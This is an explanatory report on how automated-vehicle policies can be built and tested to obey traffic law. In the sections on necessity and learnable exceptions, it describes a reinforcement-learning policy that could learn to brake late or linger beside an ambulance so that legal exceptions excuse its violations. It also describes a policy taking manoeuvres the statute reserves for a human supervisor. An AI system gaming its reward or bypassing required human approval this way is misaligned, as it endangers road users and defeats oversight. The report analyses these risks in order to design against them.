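German law treats vehicles without a human driver differently. Under § 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act (StVG), a separate statute from the StVO, such a vehicle must be able to put itself into a *minimal-risk state* if it could continue only by violating traffic law. This usually means stopping in a safe place. The vehicle then proposes manoeuvres to a human technical supervisor and supplies the data the supervisor needs to decide whether to approve one.

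Under this rule, the vehicle may cross the solid line on its own to get around an obstacle blocking its lane only if German law contains an exception for this. If there is no exception, the policy that Bogdoll and colleagues trained makes a decision that the statute reserves for a human. A compliant system would instead stop, report the obstacle and wait.

The rule prevents a manufacturer from deciding privately which traffic laws are worth obeying, and it creates a record of who approved each departure. However, a stopped vehicle can block the road, as in the simulation by Gerdes and Thornton, and a supervisor responsible for many vehicles may respond slowly. Each exception that a legislature writes into the traffic code removes a situation in which the vehicle has to stop and request approval.

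The rule is less helpful in the cyclist emergency, where the vehicle has to avoid a collision in the next two seconds and no supervisor can respond in time. The same paragraph of the StVG requires the vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm, but it does not specify which traffic rules that system may break.

### Whether a machine should judge necessity

The best argument for letting the vehicle decide whether to break a rule is that it can decide quickly. Its planner already checks several of the conditions for necessity, such as whether a collision is near, whether braking would prevent it, and whether the next lane is free. The vehicle can calculate these things when an alarmed human driver would have to guess, and it can store the data for a court to examine.

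However, a planner's failure to find a legal alternative does not prove that none existed. For example, the level-by-level planner in the previous section could fail just because it had discarded all its samples. A vehicle that treated such a failure as proof of necessity would break the law far too often. The reachability check by Lin and colleagues provides better evidence because it can show, under its assumptions, that no legal trajectory exists.

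Those assumptions can still exaggerate the danger. With set-based prediction, an empty set means that no legal trajectory avoids every position the other road users could reach. A collision may not be imminent, since most drivers will not make the worst possible move. D'Amato and colleagues address a similar problem by defining several distances around the vehicle. An emergency would exist only if a road user were predicted to cross a collision boundary close to the vehicle's body, which is much smaller than the distance required by the duty of care. The developer has to decide how certain that prediction must be, and whether the required certainty should depend on the object, such as a plastic bag or a child.

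Other conditions require judgement that planners lack. A jury, knowing what happened, decides whether a belief was reasonable and whether one harm outweighed another. A human driver reacts to a single emergency, while a developer chooses the response months in advance and installs it in every vehicle. A court may be less forgiving of a considered decision than of a reflex, and a mistake in the software will recur whenever a vehicle meets the same situation.

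Who decides whether the vehicle may break a rule can reasonably depend on the time available. When a collision is seconds away, the vehicle has to judge whether breaking the rule is necessary, because nobody else can do so in time. When it is only stuck, it can wait for a supervisor or rely on an exception in the law.

### Exceptions that a learner can exploit

Reinforcement learning adds a risk that a hand-written planner does not have. If a rule stops applying in certain situations and breaking it increases the reward, the policy may learn to bring those situations about.

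On the same country road, a fallen tree now lies 70 m ahead in place of the cyclist. The car needs 57 m to stop, so it can brake in time, but it would then have to wait. If it brakes 0.6 seconds later, it travels another 17 m first and can no longer stop before the tree. Crossing the solid line is then the only way to avoid a collision, so the necessity principle permits it, and the car passes the tree without losing much time. A reward that combines progress with an unconditional necessity exception therefore gives late braking a higher return, even though late braking creates the danger that the exception is meant to prevent.

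Florida's first condition for the necessity defence is that the defendant did not intentionally cause the emergency. D'Amato and colleagues deliberately do not apply this condition to the car's decisions on the road, because they argue that a car that has caused an emergency should still avoid hurting people, even if its manufacturer can no longer plead necessity. This is right for the car's behaviour in the emergency, but if the same principle determines the training reward, the policy could learn to cause emergencies that excuse its violations.

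The designer can apply the exception differently on the road and in training. On the road, the planner may cross the line whenever this is the only way to prevent a collision. During training, the reward function omits the penalty only if the car had been driving properly beforehand. Past-time operators can express this condition, for example by requiring that at no time in the previous five seconds did the car drive too fast for its field of view or delay necessary braking. The learner then gains nothing by causing its own emergency, as long as the list of earlier faults is complete.

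Exceptions granted by law need similar limits. Under the red-light formula of Manas and Paschke, a policy could learn to stay in front of an ambulance and use it to pass one red light after another. A tighter formula would require an active siren, limit how far the car may move beyond the line, and end the permission once the ambulance has passed. With the reduced penalties of Bogdoll and colleagues, a policy might leave its lane as soon as the lower-penalty zone begins, well before the obstacle requires it. Neither study tested for such behaviour. A test would have to include situations where the exception almost applies, such as an ambulance without a siren or a lane that only looks blocked, and count how often the policy breaks the rule anyway.

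## Vague standards and driving customs

Many ordinary duties in traffic law are less definite than legal exceptions, which at least name the situations in which they apply. Section 3(2) StVO forbids drivers to go so slowly "without good reason" that they impede the flow of traffic, and § 1(2) forbids them to hinder others more than the circumstances make unavoidable. Neither provision gives a speed or lists the good reasons, so a motion planner has to settle several times a second questions that a court can settle months later.

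### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of legal language *open texture* in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether "vehicle" includes a bicycle, roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart thought better drafting could not remove such cases. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided how to weigh the interests that an unforeseen case brings into conflict, such as quiet in the park and a child's enjoyment of the toy.

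Some terms are vague on purpose. Hart's example is "due care", the standard courts apply in negligence cases. Carefulness depends on too many details to list in advance, so people have to weigh the risks themselves, and courts correct them afterwards. "Good reason" in § 3(2) StVO works the same way. "Impeding traffic" is more like "vehicle". Crawling along an open motorway clearly impedes traffic and driving 5 km/h below the limit clearly doesn't, but a wide range of speeds in between is doubtful.

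In 2015, police in California stopped a Google test car that was driving at 24 mph (39 km/h) in a 35 mph (56 km/h) zone, with a queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. California law forbids driving so slowly as to impede "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", unless the low speed is necessary for safety or to comply with the law. A designer can often comply with a vague prohibition by avoiding anything it might cover, for example by programming the car to sound its horn only when a collision is close. This doesn't work for speed, because a car that slows down to be clearly safe may start to impede traffic.

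Under Dutch law, a program can't determine whether a manoeuvre is legal by checking only the detailed traffic rules. Most of those rules are concrete, because drivers have to coordinate quickly. But Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act forbids any behaviour that may endanger others or impede traffic, and the Act ranks above the regulations that contain the detailed rules. Article 5 therefore applies where no detailed rule does, and it overrides a detailed rule if following that rule would cause danger.

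Liability law adds further duties. In the Netherlands, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable for injuries to pedestrians and cyclists unless the accident was due to *force majeure*, an event beyond the driver's control. Courts rarely accept this defence. They expect drivers to anticipate cyclists without lights and people who suddenly cross the road, and to take extra care near bus stops. A policy could satisfy every formalized rule and still leave the vehicle's owner liable for an injury because the vehicle passed a bus stop too fast.

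### Numbers for vague words

Engineers usually replace a vague term with a threshold before writing the formula. Maierhofer and colleagues list the following values among their user-defined parameters.

| Term | Threshold in the 2020 motorway rules |
|---|---|
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 2.78 m/s (10 km/h) or less |
| Slow-moving traffic | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 8.33 m/s (30 km/h) or less |
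| Queue of vehicles | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 16.67 m/s (60 km/h) or less |
| Slightly higher speed | Less than 5.55 m/s (20 km/h) faster |
| Impeding the flow | At least 15 m/s (54 km/h) below the permitted or suggested speed |

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 75 km/h in the right-hand lane, beside a car in the left-hand lane that is travelling at 60 km/h behind three others at the same speed. The car beside it is in a queue, so rule R_I2 lets the ego vehicle pass on the right. If one of the three cars ahead speeds up to 61 km/h, only two of them still count as slow, and the queue no longer exists. The ego vehicle is now breaking the rule and has to slow down by 15 km/h. If the faster car drops back to 60 km/h, passing becomes legal again, although a human driver would have seen the same line of cars throughout.

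The definition also works oddly at the front of a queue, where it excludes the first three cars because it counts only the vehicles ahead. In a line of ten cars, the ego vehicle may pass the last seven on the right but not the first three. The definition also ignores the gaps between cars, so three cars spread over 200 m count the same as three driving bumper to bumper.

The threshold for impeding traffic departs further from the statute. The predicate compares the ego vehicle's speed with the permitted speed, regardless of whether anyone is behind. A car travelling at 70 km/h on an empty motorway with a limit of 130 km/h therefore violates the rule without impeding anyone. The formula also reduces "good reason" to a few conditions, such as a slow vehicle ahead or limited visibility. It omits other reasons that the law would accept, such as slowing down because a load on the roof has come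 loose. On the road where the Google car was driving, only 18 km/h below the limit, the motorway threshold of 54 km/h below the limit would be too lenient. A car could pass the check there at 3 km/h.

Formalized rules omit some vague terms altogether. Section 7(2a) StVO lets drivers pass a slow queue on the right at a slightly higher speed and "with utmost caution". The formula sets a numerical limit for the speed but leaves out the requirement for caution. A driver who follows both requirements will probably pass more slowly if a car in the queue seems about to pull out, whereas a policy rewarded for progress has a reason to pass every queue at 19 km/h faster than the queue is moving.

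The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of logic. The literature interprets "enough distance" to the vehicle ahead in at least four ways. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle reacts within 0.3 seconds, so two cars at the same speed need only a short gap. Manas and colleagues mention a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. *Law and Order* (Stampf, Knuth and colleagues, 2024) gives half that distance as the minimum for calculating fines. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) uses the three-second gap recommended in the United States.

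| Reading of "enough distance" | Gap at 100 km/h | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with the 2020 parameters, equal speeds | 10 m | 0.4 s |
| German minimum for fines | 25 m | 0.9 s |
| Half the speedometer reading | 50 m | 1.8 s |
| Three-second rule | 83 m | 3.0 s |

A vehicle driving 15 m behind another at 100 km/h satisfies the formalized rule, but its owner could still be fined. The formula gives the gap that a fast-reacting machine needs to avoid a collision, whereas the fine depends only on the gap.

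Thresholds can also come from data. Manas and colleagues describe a monitoring system by Yu and others that uses hundreds of recorded lane changes to determine how far a car must drift sideways before it interferes with its neighbours. They also describe work by McLachlan and others that allows 5 percent above the speed limit to match actual enforcement. Courts consider what drivers normally do, which supports basing thresholds on driving data. However, if most drivers follow too closely, the following distance derived from their driving will be too short. The 5 percent tolerance is different because a speed limit is already a number, so there is no vagueness to resolve.

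### Who decides what the words mean

#### Regulators

A regulator, rather than each developer, could set the thresholds, as with the Chinese following distances of 50 and 100 m and the German minimum distances for fines. The numbers would then have public authority, every manufacturer would use the same ones, and a developer could put them directly into a formula. As the German example shows, a number can set a minimum while the vague general duty still requires a longer gap in rain.

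Fixed numbers bring back the problem Hart described, because the regulator cannot foresee every situation any more than the legislator could. They also create the abrupt changes seen in the queue example. If the numbers apply only to automated vehicles, the same road will have two standards of "enough distance". If they apply to everyone, they may not account for what machines do better. For example, a minimum gap of 1.8 seconds would be the same for a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds as for a human driver who reacts more slowly.

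#### Comparison with a good driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British criminal law already uses a similar standard, defining careless driving as driving below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The Act separately requires an acceptably low risk of traffic infractions, so a manufacturer cannot defend systematic speeding just by showing that careful drivers also speed.

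This standard adapts to situations nobody foresaw. A court can ask what a careful driver would have done near a burst water main without first finding a rule about water mains. Judges, juries and driving examiners have long experience with such comparisons, and the public can understand them.

A program cannot optimize for careful driving until someone specifies how a careful driver behaves. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, does this for emergencies. It models a competent and careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the danger when a car cuts in, takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. This turns the vague standard into a set of thresholds. At 100 km/h, the modelled driver travels 32 m before braking, while a vehicle with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds travels 8 m. If the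 vehicle only has to match the modelled driver, it may legally have a collision that it could have avoided.

The comparison with careful drivers also works better for a fleet than for a single decision. Crash statistics can show that a thousand vehicles are safer on average, but not whether one of them was right to pull out in front of a bus. Dutch courts set a higher standard in collisions between motor vehicles, where in practice only a perfect driver fully escapes liability.

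#### Language models that interpret the law

A language model could interpret the vague terms during the drive. Manas and colleagues describe one such system, *Driving with Regulation* (Cai and colleagues, 2024), which retrieves the traffic laws that apply to the scene and uses a language model to interpret them and advise the planner. When the vehicle approaches a school bus with flashing lights, for example, the system retrieves the relevant law and concludes that the vehicle should stop. It also distinguishes binding laws from guidelines and gives its reasons in plain language.

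The main advantage is that nobody has to formalize the whole traffic code, and the same model could drive in another country if its database contained that country's laws. A language model can also take account of facts that no threshold includes, such as a loose load or a child holding a ball at the kerb. Investigators can examine the model's explanation after an accident, although a plausible explanation may not describe the actual cause of the decision.

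Manas and colleagues consider the system experimental and warn that language models may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions. Models have improved since 2024, but better accuracy doesn't settle who has the authority to interpret the law. If two manufacturers' models interpret "good reason" differently, their cars will apply the same law differently until a court decides which interpretation is correct. A software update could also change the interpretation without any change in the law.

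Time is another difficulty, since a planner may need a new decision every few tenths of a second. SANDRA, the 2025 system in which a language model ranks possible actions, handles this by checking each action formally and keeping a fail-safe trajectory ready. A similar design could limit the effects of a bad interpretation of the law, but only where the rules have been formalized. The formal check can stop the vehicle from exceeding a speed limit, but it cannot determine whether the model was right about due care, because no formula for due care exists.

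Manas and colleagues describe a more cautious alternative, in which legal experts write rules in restricted English and a program compiles them into MTL. The same sentence then always yields the same formula, and a person remains responsible for the interpretation, but the experts still have to replace "good reason" with something the program can compile.

### How often people break the formalized rules

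Human driving can help show what vague terms mean in practice, but human drivers often break the formalized rules. In the highD recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated, each several seconds long, only 62.9 percent of vehicles always kept the safe distance, and 77.9 percent stayed within the speed limit. Almost all complied with the rules on traffic flow (99.8 percent) and on passing on the right (99.2 percent), but only 36.6 percent complied with every rule.

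The violation rates for the individual rules add up to 65.3 percent, and 63.4 percent of the vehicles broke at least one rule, so very few vehicles can have broken more than one. The violations were therefore spread across many drivers rather than concentrated in a small, reckless group. Over a longer drive, the share of drivers with at least one violation would probably be higher.

Some of these violations are small. The speed rule includes the 80 km/h limit for lorries, so a lorry driving at 82 km/h violates it. A vehicle violates the distance rule if its gap is too short at any moment. But the required gap is short because it assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. With a realistic human reaction time, even fewer vehicles would have passed.

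Bogdoll and colleagues measured the degree of compliance instead. They analysed the Waymo Open Motion dataset, which contains more than 100,000 segments of 20 seconds each from six American cities. Their distance score is the actual gap divided by the three-second gap, capped at 1. A car that needs a 9 m gap and keeps 8.5 m scores 0.94. Their speed score is the speed limit divided by the actual speed, also capped at 1.

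The average score was 0.867 for distance and 0.967 for speed. More than half the drivers kept the full three-second gap, and almost 80 percent scored at least 0.75. Drivers strictly observed the speed limit more than 60 percent of the time, and speed scores below 0.75 were rare. Bogdoll and colleagues take this to mean that drivers usually stay within 25 percent of the limit, but a score of 0.75 corresponds to driving a third above it.

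The distance figures probably overstate compliance, because a car with no vehicle ahead automatically satisfies the rule and scores 1. The speed figures may understate it, because the researchers excluded vehicles travelling below 80 percent of the limit to remove parked and congested traffic. The three-second gap is only a recommendation, so a driver who keeps a two-second gap has not necessarily broken the law.

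Bogdoll and colleagues suggest that drivers comply more closely with speed limits because the police enforce them more and the penalties are higher. If so, the recordings partly reflect which violations drivers expect to go unpunished. A threshold learned from the recordings would be stricter where the police have more cameras, even if the roads are equally dangerous.

### A law-abiding car among human drivers

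A *driving custom* is a regular practice that other drivers expect, whether or not the law permits it. Examples include mild speeding and closing a gap to stop others from cutting in. A common worry is that automated vehicles that don't follow these customs will hold up traffic.

*Non-Compliant Behaviour of Automated Vehicles in a Mixed Traffic Environment* (Mischinger-Rodziewicz, Hofbaur and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this worry by simulating a motorway with an on-ramp. Automated vehicles made up 25 or 50 percent of the traffic and had to keep a minimum time gap of 0.9, 1.35 or 1.8 seconds. In half of these scenarios, they could temporarily use a shorter gap near the ramp (0.6 to 1 second, for 3 to 5 seconds). The table compares travel times on the main road with those in a scenario with only human drivers, where congestion on the ramp lasted 32.6 minutes.

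| Automated share | Minimum gap | Travel time, shorter gaps prohibited | Travel time, shorter gaps permitted | Ramp congestion, prohibited | Ramp congestion, permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.9 s | −8% | −7% | 37.9 min | 36.9 min |
| 25% | 1.35 s | +9% | +9% | 47.5 min | 47.9 min |
| 25% | 1.8 s | +28% | +29% | 56.2 min | 46.6 min |
| 50% | 0.9 s | −23% | −22% | 22.7 min | 24.3 min |
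| 50% | 1.35 s | −4% | 0% | 42.6 min | 41.7 min |
| 50% | 1.8 s | +41% | +42% | 69.5 min | 58.9 min |

Letting cars break the rule made little difference on the main road. It shortened congestion on the ramp by about 10 minutes when the normal gap was 1.8 seconds, and hardly at all otherwise. The length of the normal gap had a much larger effect. With half the traffic automated, travel time fell by 23 percent at 0.9 seconds and rose by 41 percent at 1.8 seconds. The shorter gap is the German minimum for avoiding a fine and the longer one is the half-speedometer rule, so both are defensible readings of "enough distance". In this simulation, the effect of law-abiding cars on traffic therefore depends mainly on how someone has interpreted that vague term.

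Maierhofer and colleagues are also optimistic that automated vehicles can obey the rules and keep up with traffic, because the vehicles react faster than people. The simulation supports this only if the law lets the vehicles use their faster reactions to drive closer together. The simulation covers one type of road layout, and real drivers might respond to automated cars in ways the model omits.

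#### What passengers want

Stampf and colleagues surveyed 49 German drivers online, showing them videos of an automated vehicle that obeyed the law even when this inconvenienced its user. The vehicle kept to 60 km/h while others overtook, left a gap that other cars kept filling, or drove past a friend who was waiting in a no-stopping zone. In the no-stopping scenario, 35 participants said they would have stopped if they had been driving, but only 16 wanted the automated vehicle to stop. In the speeding scenario, 31 would have driven faster themselves, but only 9 wanted the vehicle to do so. In each scenario, at least half said they would take over control.

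The researchers then put 30 people in a virtual-reality simulator and asked them to pick up a man in a no-stopping zone. A legal parking area was 250 m further on. When they drove manually, 25 stopped illegally, or 27 if other cars were parked illegally nearby. When the automated vehicle warned them and asked whether it should stop anyway, 21 told it to stop, or 25 if other cars were parked illegally nearby. When the vehicle refused to stop there, everyone ended up in the parking area.

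Participants rated their conflict with the vehicle at 1.80 out of 5 in ordinary manual driving and between 3.15 and 3.32 in the automated conditions. A manual car that only warned them about the no-stopping zone scored 3.24, so the reminder of the law probably caused the conflict, rather than the automation. The refusal didn't reduce overall trust, which was 3.87 with the vehicle that refused and 3.44 in manual driving.

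The participants were mostly young, and the simulator put them under no actual time pressure. Still, the results weaken the argument that customers will reject a car that obeys the law. Many people seem to want a law-abiding car and the option to break the law themselves. A manufacturer can provide this option by letting the passenger confirm an illegal request, and most participants used it.

### Tesla's rolling stops

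Many American drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely if nobody else is there. In October 2020 Tesla programmed this custom, known as a *rolling stop*, into the test version of its Full Self-Driving software, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. The car could drive through an intersection with stop signs on all sides at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), but only if it detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists, visibility was sufficient, and all the roads had speed limits of 30 mph or less.

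After meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles in early 2022 and disabled the function with a software update. It issued the recall because failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash, though it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

Tesla's conditions were a reasonable description of when a rolling stop is harmless. A car travelling at 9 km/h that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within about 1.1 m. But the conditions depend on the car detecting everyone nearby, and a full stop gives its sensors and the supervising driver more time to notice a cyclist they have missed. The full-stop rule therefore protects people best when the software wrongly judges that the conditions are met.

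The rolling stop also differs from the problems that open texture causes, because "stop" is a precise term. A monitor needs a small tolerance for measurement error, but Maierhofer and colleagues use 0.01 m/s, and 9 km/h is 250 times that. Tesla replaced a clear duty with what drivers do in practice, and it had no emergency that could support a plea of necessity.

Tesla could switch the function off because engineers had written it explicitly. A policy trained on recordings of human drivers can learn to make rolling stops without anyone programming it to. Its developer would have to notice the behavior and either remove it through further training or block it with a safety layer.

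### Whether to copy customs

The best argument for copying customs is that drivers rely on them to predict each other, so a strictly legal car can be both slower and more dangerous. A driver following a car towards a stop sign at an empty intersection may expect it to roll through, and may be too close to brake in time if it stops completely. At a four-way stop, drivers often edge forward to show that they intend to go. Manas and colleagues point out that an automated vehicle that never does this might wait forever, although edging forward too early can be a violation. Other drivers may also learn to exploit a car that always gives way.

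Copying human drivers has a cumulative effect, however. A software rule applies to a whole fleet rather than one driver. Suppose every automated car drives 5 percent above the limit because most people in the data do. Human drivers who like to go slightly faster than the rest may then speed up. If they do, the normal speed will be higher when the developer next collects data, and the recordings will include the developer's own cars. Actual speeds would move further above the posted limit, and a legislature that wanted slower traffic would have to change the software as well as the limit.

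A car can be predictable without breaking the law. The ego vehicle can anticipate that people will roll through stop signs without doing so itself. Manas and colleagues describe a similar approach by Gressenbuch and Althoff, which calculates how well other vehicles satisfy the formalized rules and trains a neural network to predict when one is about to break a rule. A car with this ability could brake earlier and more gently before a stop sign when the driver behind is too close, and still come to a complete stop. Dutch liability law in effect requires such anticipation, since it makes owners pay for many accidents that begin with a cyclist's or pedestrian's mistake.

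Customs deserve more weight where the law is vague. If nobody has defined a "slightly higher speed", the speed at which careful drivers pass a queue is good evidence of what the phrase means, and driving at that speed breaks no clear rule. California's provision on slow driving even refers to the normal movement of traffic. But it exempts a low speed that is necessary to comply with the law, so a car at the speed limit does not violate it, even if the drivers behind want to go faster.

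## Testing whether a policy complies

To check whether a policy obeys the formalized rules, a tester runs it on many drives and passes the recordings to a *monitor*, the program that evaluates the formulas. The monitor determines which predicates hold at each time step, then combines the results using the formula's operators.

A monitor that runs after a drive has the whole recording, but an *online* monitor runs while the vehicle is moving. How soon it can reach a verdict depends on the temporal operators in the rule. The safe-distance rule R_G1 refers only to the present and the past, so the monitor can evaluate each moment immediately, as long as it stores when each nearby car last began to cut in. The rule for crossing ships allows 130 seconds for the required manoeuvre, so an online monitor may return "undecided" for more than two minutes.

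In a simulator, the monitor receives the true positions of all vehicles, but on the road it usually depends on the vehicle's own sensors. If the camera misses a no-overtaking sign, the monitor records illegal overtaking as compliant. A reliable audit therefore needs some independent data, such as a map of the signs. The sampling rate also matters. A monitor that takes a reading every 0.2 seconds can miss a 0.1-second stop and falsely report a violation.

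### Predicting violations

An online monitor detects a violation only once it has begun. This is too late if another driver is running a red light and the ego vehicle's planner assumed everyone would stop. Gressenbuch and Althoff (2021), in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, trained neural networks to predict violations up to 4 seconds ahead from the previous 1.6 seconds of motion. They used the highD motorway recordings and three rules: safe distance, unnecessary braking and the speed limit.

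The networks received the robustness of each predicate in a rule, such as how many metres a gap exceeded the required distance by. For comparison, the researchers used a conventional model that predicts each vehicle's path and then runs a monitor on the predicted path. They also rewrote the braking rule so that a driver may always brake at up to 2 m/s². Harder braking is legal only if the vehicle directly ahead is too close or the driver is braking less than 2 m/s² harder than that vehicle.

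Vehicles exceeded the speed limit in 36.65 percent of time steps, kept too little distance in 11.47 percent and braked unnecessarily in 0.02 percent. A program that never predicts unnecessary braking would be right 99.98 percent of the time without detecting any violations. Instead of accuracy, Gressenbuch and Althoff measured how many of the violations a network found and how many of its alarms were correct, and gave more weight to missed violations than to false alarms.

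The networks predicted speeding best, though no better than the conventional model did. Their speeding predictions were almost as good 4 seconds ahead as a moment ahead. They predicted safe-distance violations better than the conventional model, but less well further into the future. They did much worse on unnecessary braking and failed to recognize violations of that rule more than about 2 seconds ahead. Gressenbuch and Althoff point out that such braking by definition has no apparent cause, so there may be no pattern to learn.

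The speeding result is less impressive than it looks, because a car that is speeding now will usually still be speeding in 4 seconds. A program that repeated the current verdict would probably score well too. A harder test would count only violations that had not yet begun when the prediction was made. The motorway recordings also don't include anyone running a red light, the kind of violation where a warning would help most.

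### How the measure changes the verdict

Suppose a policy drives 1,000 episodes of 20 seconds each, and a monitor checks compliance ten times per second. A rule applies in 20 of the episodes, and the policy breaks it in 5 of them, for one second each time. The policy then complies in 99.5% of all episodes, 75% of the episodes where the rule applies, and 99.975% of all readings.

| Measure | Calculation | Compliance |
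|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a violation | 995 of 1,000 | 99.5% |
| Episodes without a violation, where the rule applied | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Time steps without a violation | 199,950 of 200,000 | 99.975% |

The rate over all episodes helps estimate how often a passenger will experience a violation. It is a poor test of whether the policy has learned the rule, because 980 of the episodes satisfy the rule vacuously. A second policy that met the situation only four times and broke the rule every time would score 99.6 percent over all episodes, slightly better than the first policy, but zero over the episodes where the rule applied.

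Counting only the relevant episodes requires a definition of when a rule applies, and a loose definition still includes episodes where complying is easy. Formally, R_G1 applies whenever there is a vehicle ahead in the same lane, even if it is 200 m away and keeping a safe distance takes no skill. A tester could count only the moments when the gap was less than twice the required distance, but would have to choose that limit and state it.

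Violation counts also don't measure severity. A policy that exceeds the speed limit by 60 km/h in one episode has fewer violations than one that exceeds it by 1 km/h in five. An average over all episodes would hide the extreme case. For each rule, a test report should therefore give the number of times the rule applied, the number of violations, and the size of the worst one.

Even the human violation rates from highD depend on how violations are counted. Maierhofer and colleagues found that 37.1 percent of vehicles broke the safe-distance rule at least once, whereas Gressenbuch and Althoff found violations in 11.47 percent of time steps. Comparing a policy's violations per time step with the human rate per vehicle would make the policy look about three times better than it is.

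### Statistical limits of a clean record

A policy can have no violations in a test and still break the rules regularly. If its probability of a violation in each trial is p, the probability that n independent trials all comply is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence is the p for which this equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

In the ship study, the policies with a safety layer had no violations in 49 recorded encounters, so the bound is 5.9 percent. For the study's 600 constructed encounters, the bound is 0.5 percent. Small tests are also imprecise when they find violations. With 5 violations in 20 relevant episodes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true violation rate runs from about 9 to 49 percent.

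These calculations assume independent trials. The researchers trained ten ship policies with different random seeds and tested them all on the same 49 encounters, so the 490 runs don't count as 490 independent encounters. Likewise, the 300 frames of a 12-second motorway recording usually show one traffic situation. The trials must also resemble the traffic that the policy will later meet, and one month of shipping off one coast may not.

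Testing takes many episodes when a rule rarely applies. To show that a policy breaks a rule in fewer than 1 in 10,000 relevant situations, a tester needs to observe about 30,000 such situations without a violation. If the rule applies in 20 of every 1,000 episodes, this takes about 1.5 million episodes. Strictly speaking, the tester has to restart the count after every update that could change the policy's behaviour.

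A proof does not have this limit, because it covers every case that meets its assumptions. Testing is still useful, but it should concentrate on those assumptions, such as the assumption that the ship layer has exact information about the other vessel's movements. For a layer that relies on set-based prediction, a tester could measure how often real drivers brake harder than the assumed limit. Neither tests nor proofs can show that the formula matches the law.

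### Sources of test situations

**Recorded traffic** contains real human behaviour, but in most of the motorway experiments the recorded cars cannot react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle slows from 30 to 25 m/s to restore a safe gap, a car 20 m behind it with a recorded speed of 30 m/s will hit it about 4 seconds later, although a real driver would have braked. Testers often exclude such collisions, but this also excludes any that the policy would really have caused by stopping suddenly and unnecessarily. The recorded drivers also reacted to the driver the policy replaced, so they may make room for a lane change that the policy never makes.

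**Reactive simulation** solves this problem by giving the other cars a driver model, but the results then depend on that model. If the simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, a policy can cut in recklessly without a collision. Some rules cannot be tested because the simulator lacks the objects they involve.

**Searching for violations** is a way to find rare failures with fewer tests. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) wrote 24 provisions of Chinese traffic law in a language based on STL and tested two versions of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Their program lists the ways each formula can fail and uses robustness to measure how close a test came to any of them. It keeps the scenarios that came closest, changes and recombines details such as the other cars' speeds and the weather, and tests the new versions. Each run consists of 420 tests.

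Apollo violated 14 of the 24 provisions, and 173 of the generated scenarios led to accidents. In one case Apollo hesitated at a yellow light and then crossed the junction on red, and in another it drove fast through heavy rain or fog. Apollo 6.0 caused 96 of the accidents and Apollo 5.0 caused 77. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the deep-learning model that version 6.0 uses to make decisions, but they did not test the same version with and without the model.

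The search found only slightly more violations than random testing. The formulas can be violated in 82 ways. For Apollo 6.0, the search found between 23.5 and 25 of these on average in each of three traffic situations, while the same number of random tests found between 18.75 and 21.25. For Apollo 5.0, the search found at most 2.25 more violations than random testing.

Some behaviour that violates the formulas may also be legal. In the translation of the law that Sun and colleagues quote, vehicles "are allowed to pass" on green, but their formula requires a car near the stop line to start moving within two time steps unless someone with priority is in the way. Apollo violated the formula when it stayed behind a stationary car at a green light instead of overtaking it. The researchers describe this as inefficient, but the quoted law does not seem to forbid it. Formula violations therefore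 need a legal check before they are counted as offences.

The 173 accidents also don't give an accident rate, because the program deliberately searched for failures. A search can prove that a violation is possible, but if it finds none, there is no equivalent of the 3/n bound, because its tests are not a random sample of traffic.

**Generating scenarios from specifications** gives the tester more control. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the desired scenario in an STL formula and calculate traffic that satisfies it. Their formula for a cut-in requires an attacker vehicle to enter the ego vehicle's lane with an unsafe gap, but the ego vehicle must still be able to avoid a crash.

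The program begins with an existing traffic scene. It first keeps the ego vehicle on its original path and changes the attacker's path as little as possible. It then fixes the attacker's path and calculates the ego vehicle's response. Each clause of the formula may change only one vehicle's path. When Zeng and colleagues removed this restriction, the share of valid scenarios fell from 71 to 1 percent, because the easiest way to protect the ego vehicle was to move the attacker out of the way.

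A language model can draft the formula from a description, although only 152 of 698 attempts produced a valid scenario. A bad scenario formula wastes a test, which is less harmful than a mistranslated traffic rule that can lead testers to certify illegal driving.

Zeng and colleagues tested two learned planners on 100 generated scenarios and on the unedited scenes they came from. They counted a planner as failing if it was at fault in a collision or left the drivable area. With scenes from the nuScenes dataset, Flow Planner failed in 17 percent of the generated scenarios and 2 percent of the originals, while Diffusion Planner failed in 6 percent of the generated scenarios and close to 0 percent of the originals. The experiment did not measure compliance with traffic rules, but the same method could generate situations in which a rule or an exception only just applies.

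The failure rate depends on how hard the tester makes the scenario. In one set of 64 scenes in which the vehicle ahead brakes, Flow Planner failed in 13 percent at the standard setting and in 42 percent when the formula required a more dangerous attack. Neither figure estimates how often the planner would fail on a real road.

In all 284 valid scenarios from the main comparison, the ego vehicle could have avoided a collision by braking at no more than 2 m/s² once the attack was visible. A compliance test similarly needs to check that the policy had a legal alternative, because otherwise breaking a rule is weak evidence against it.

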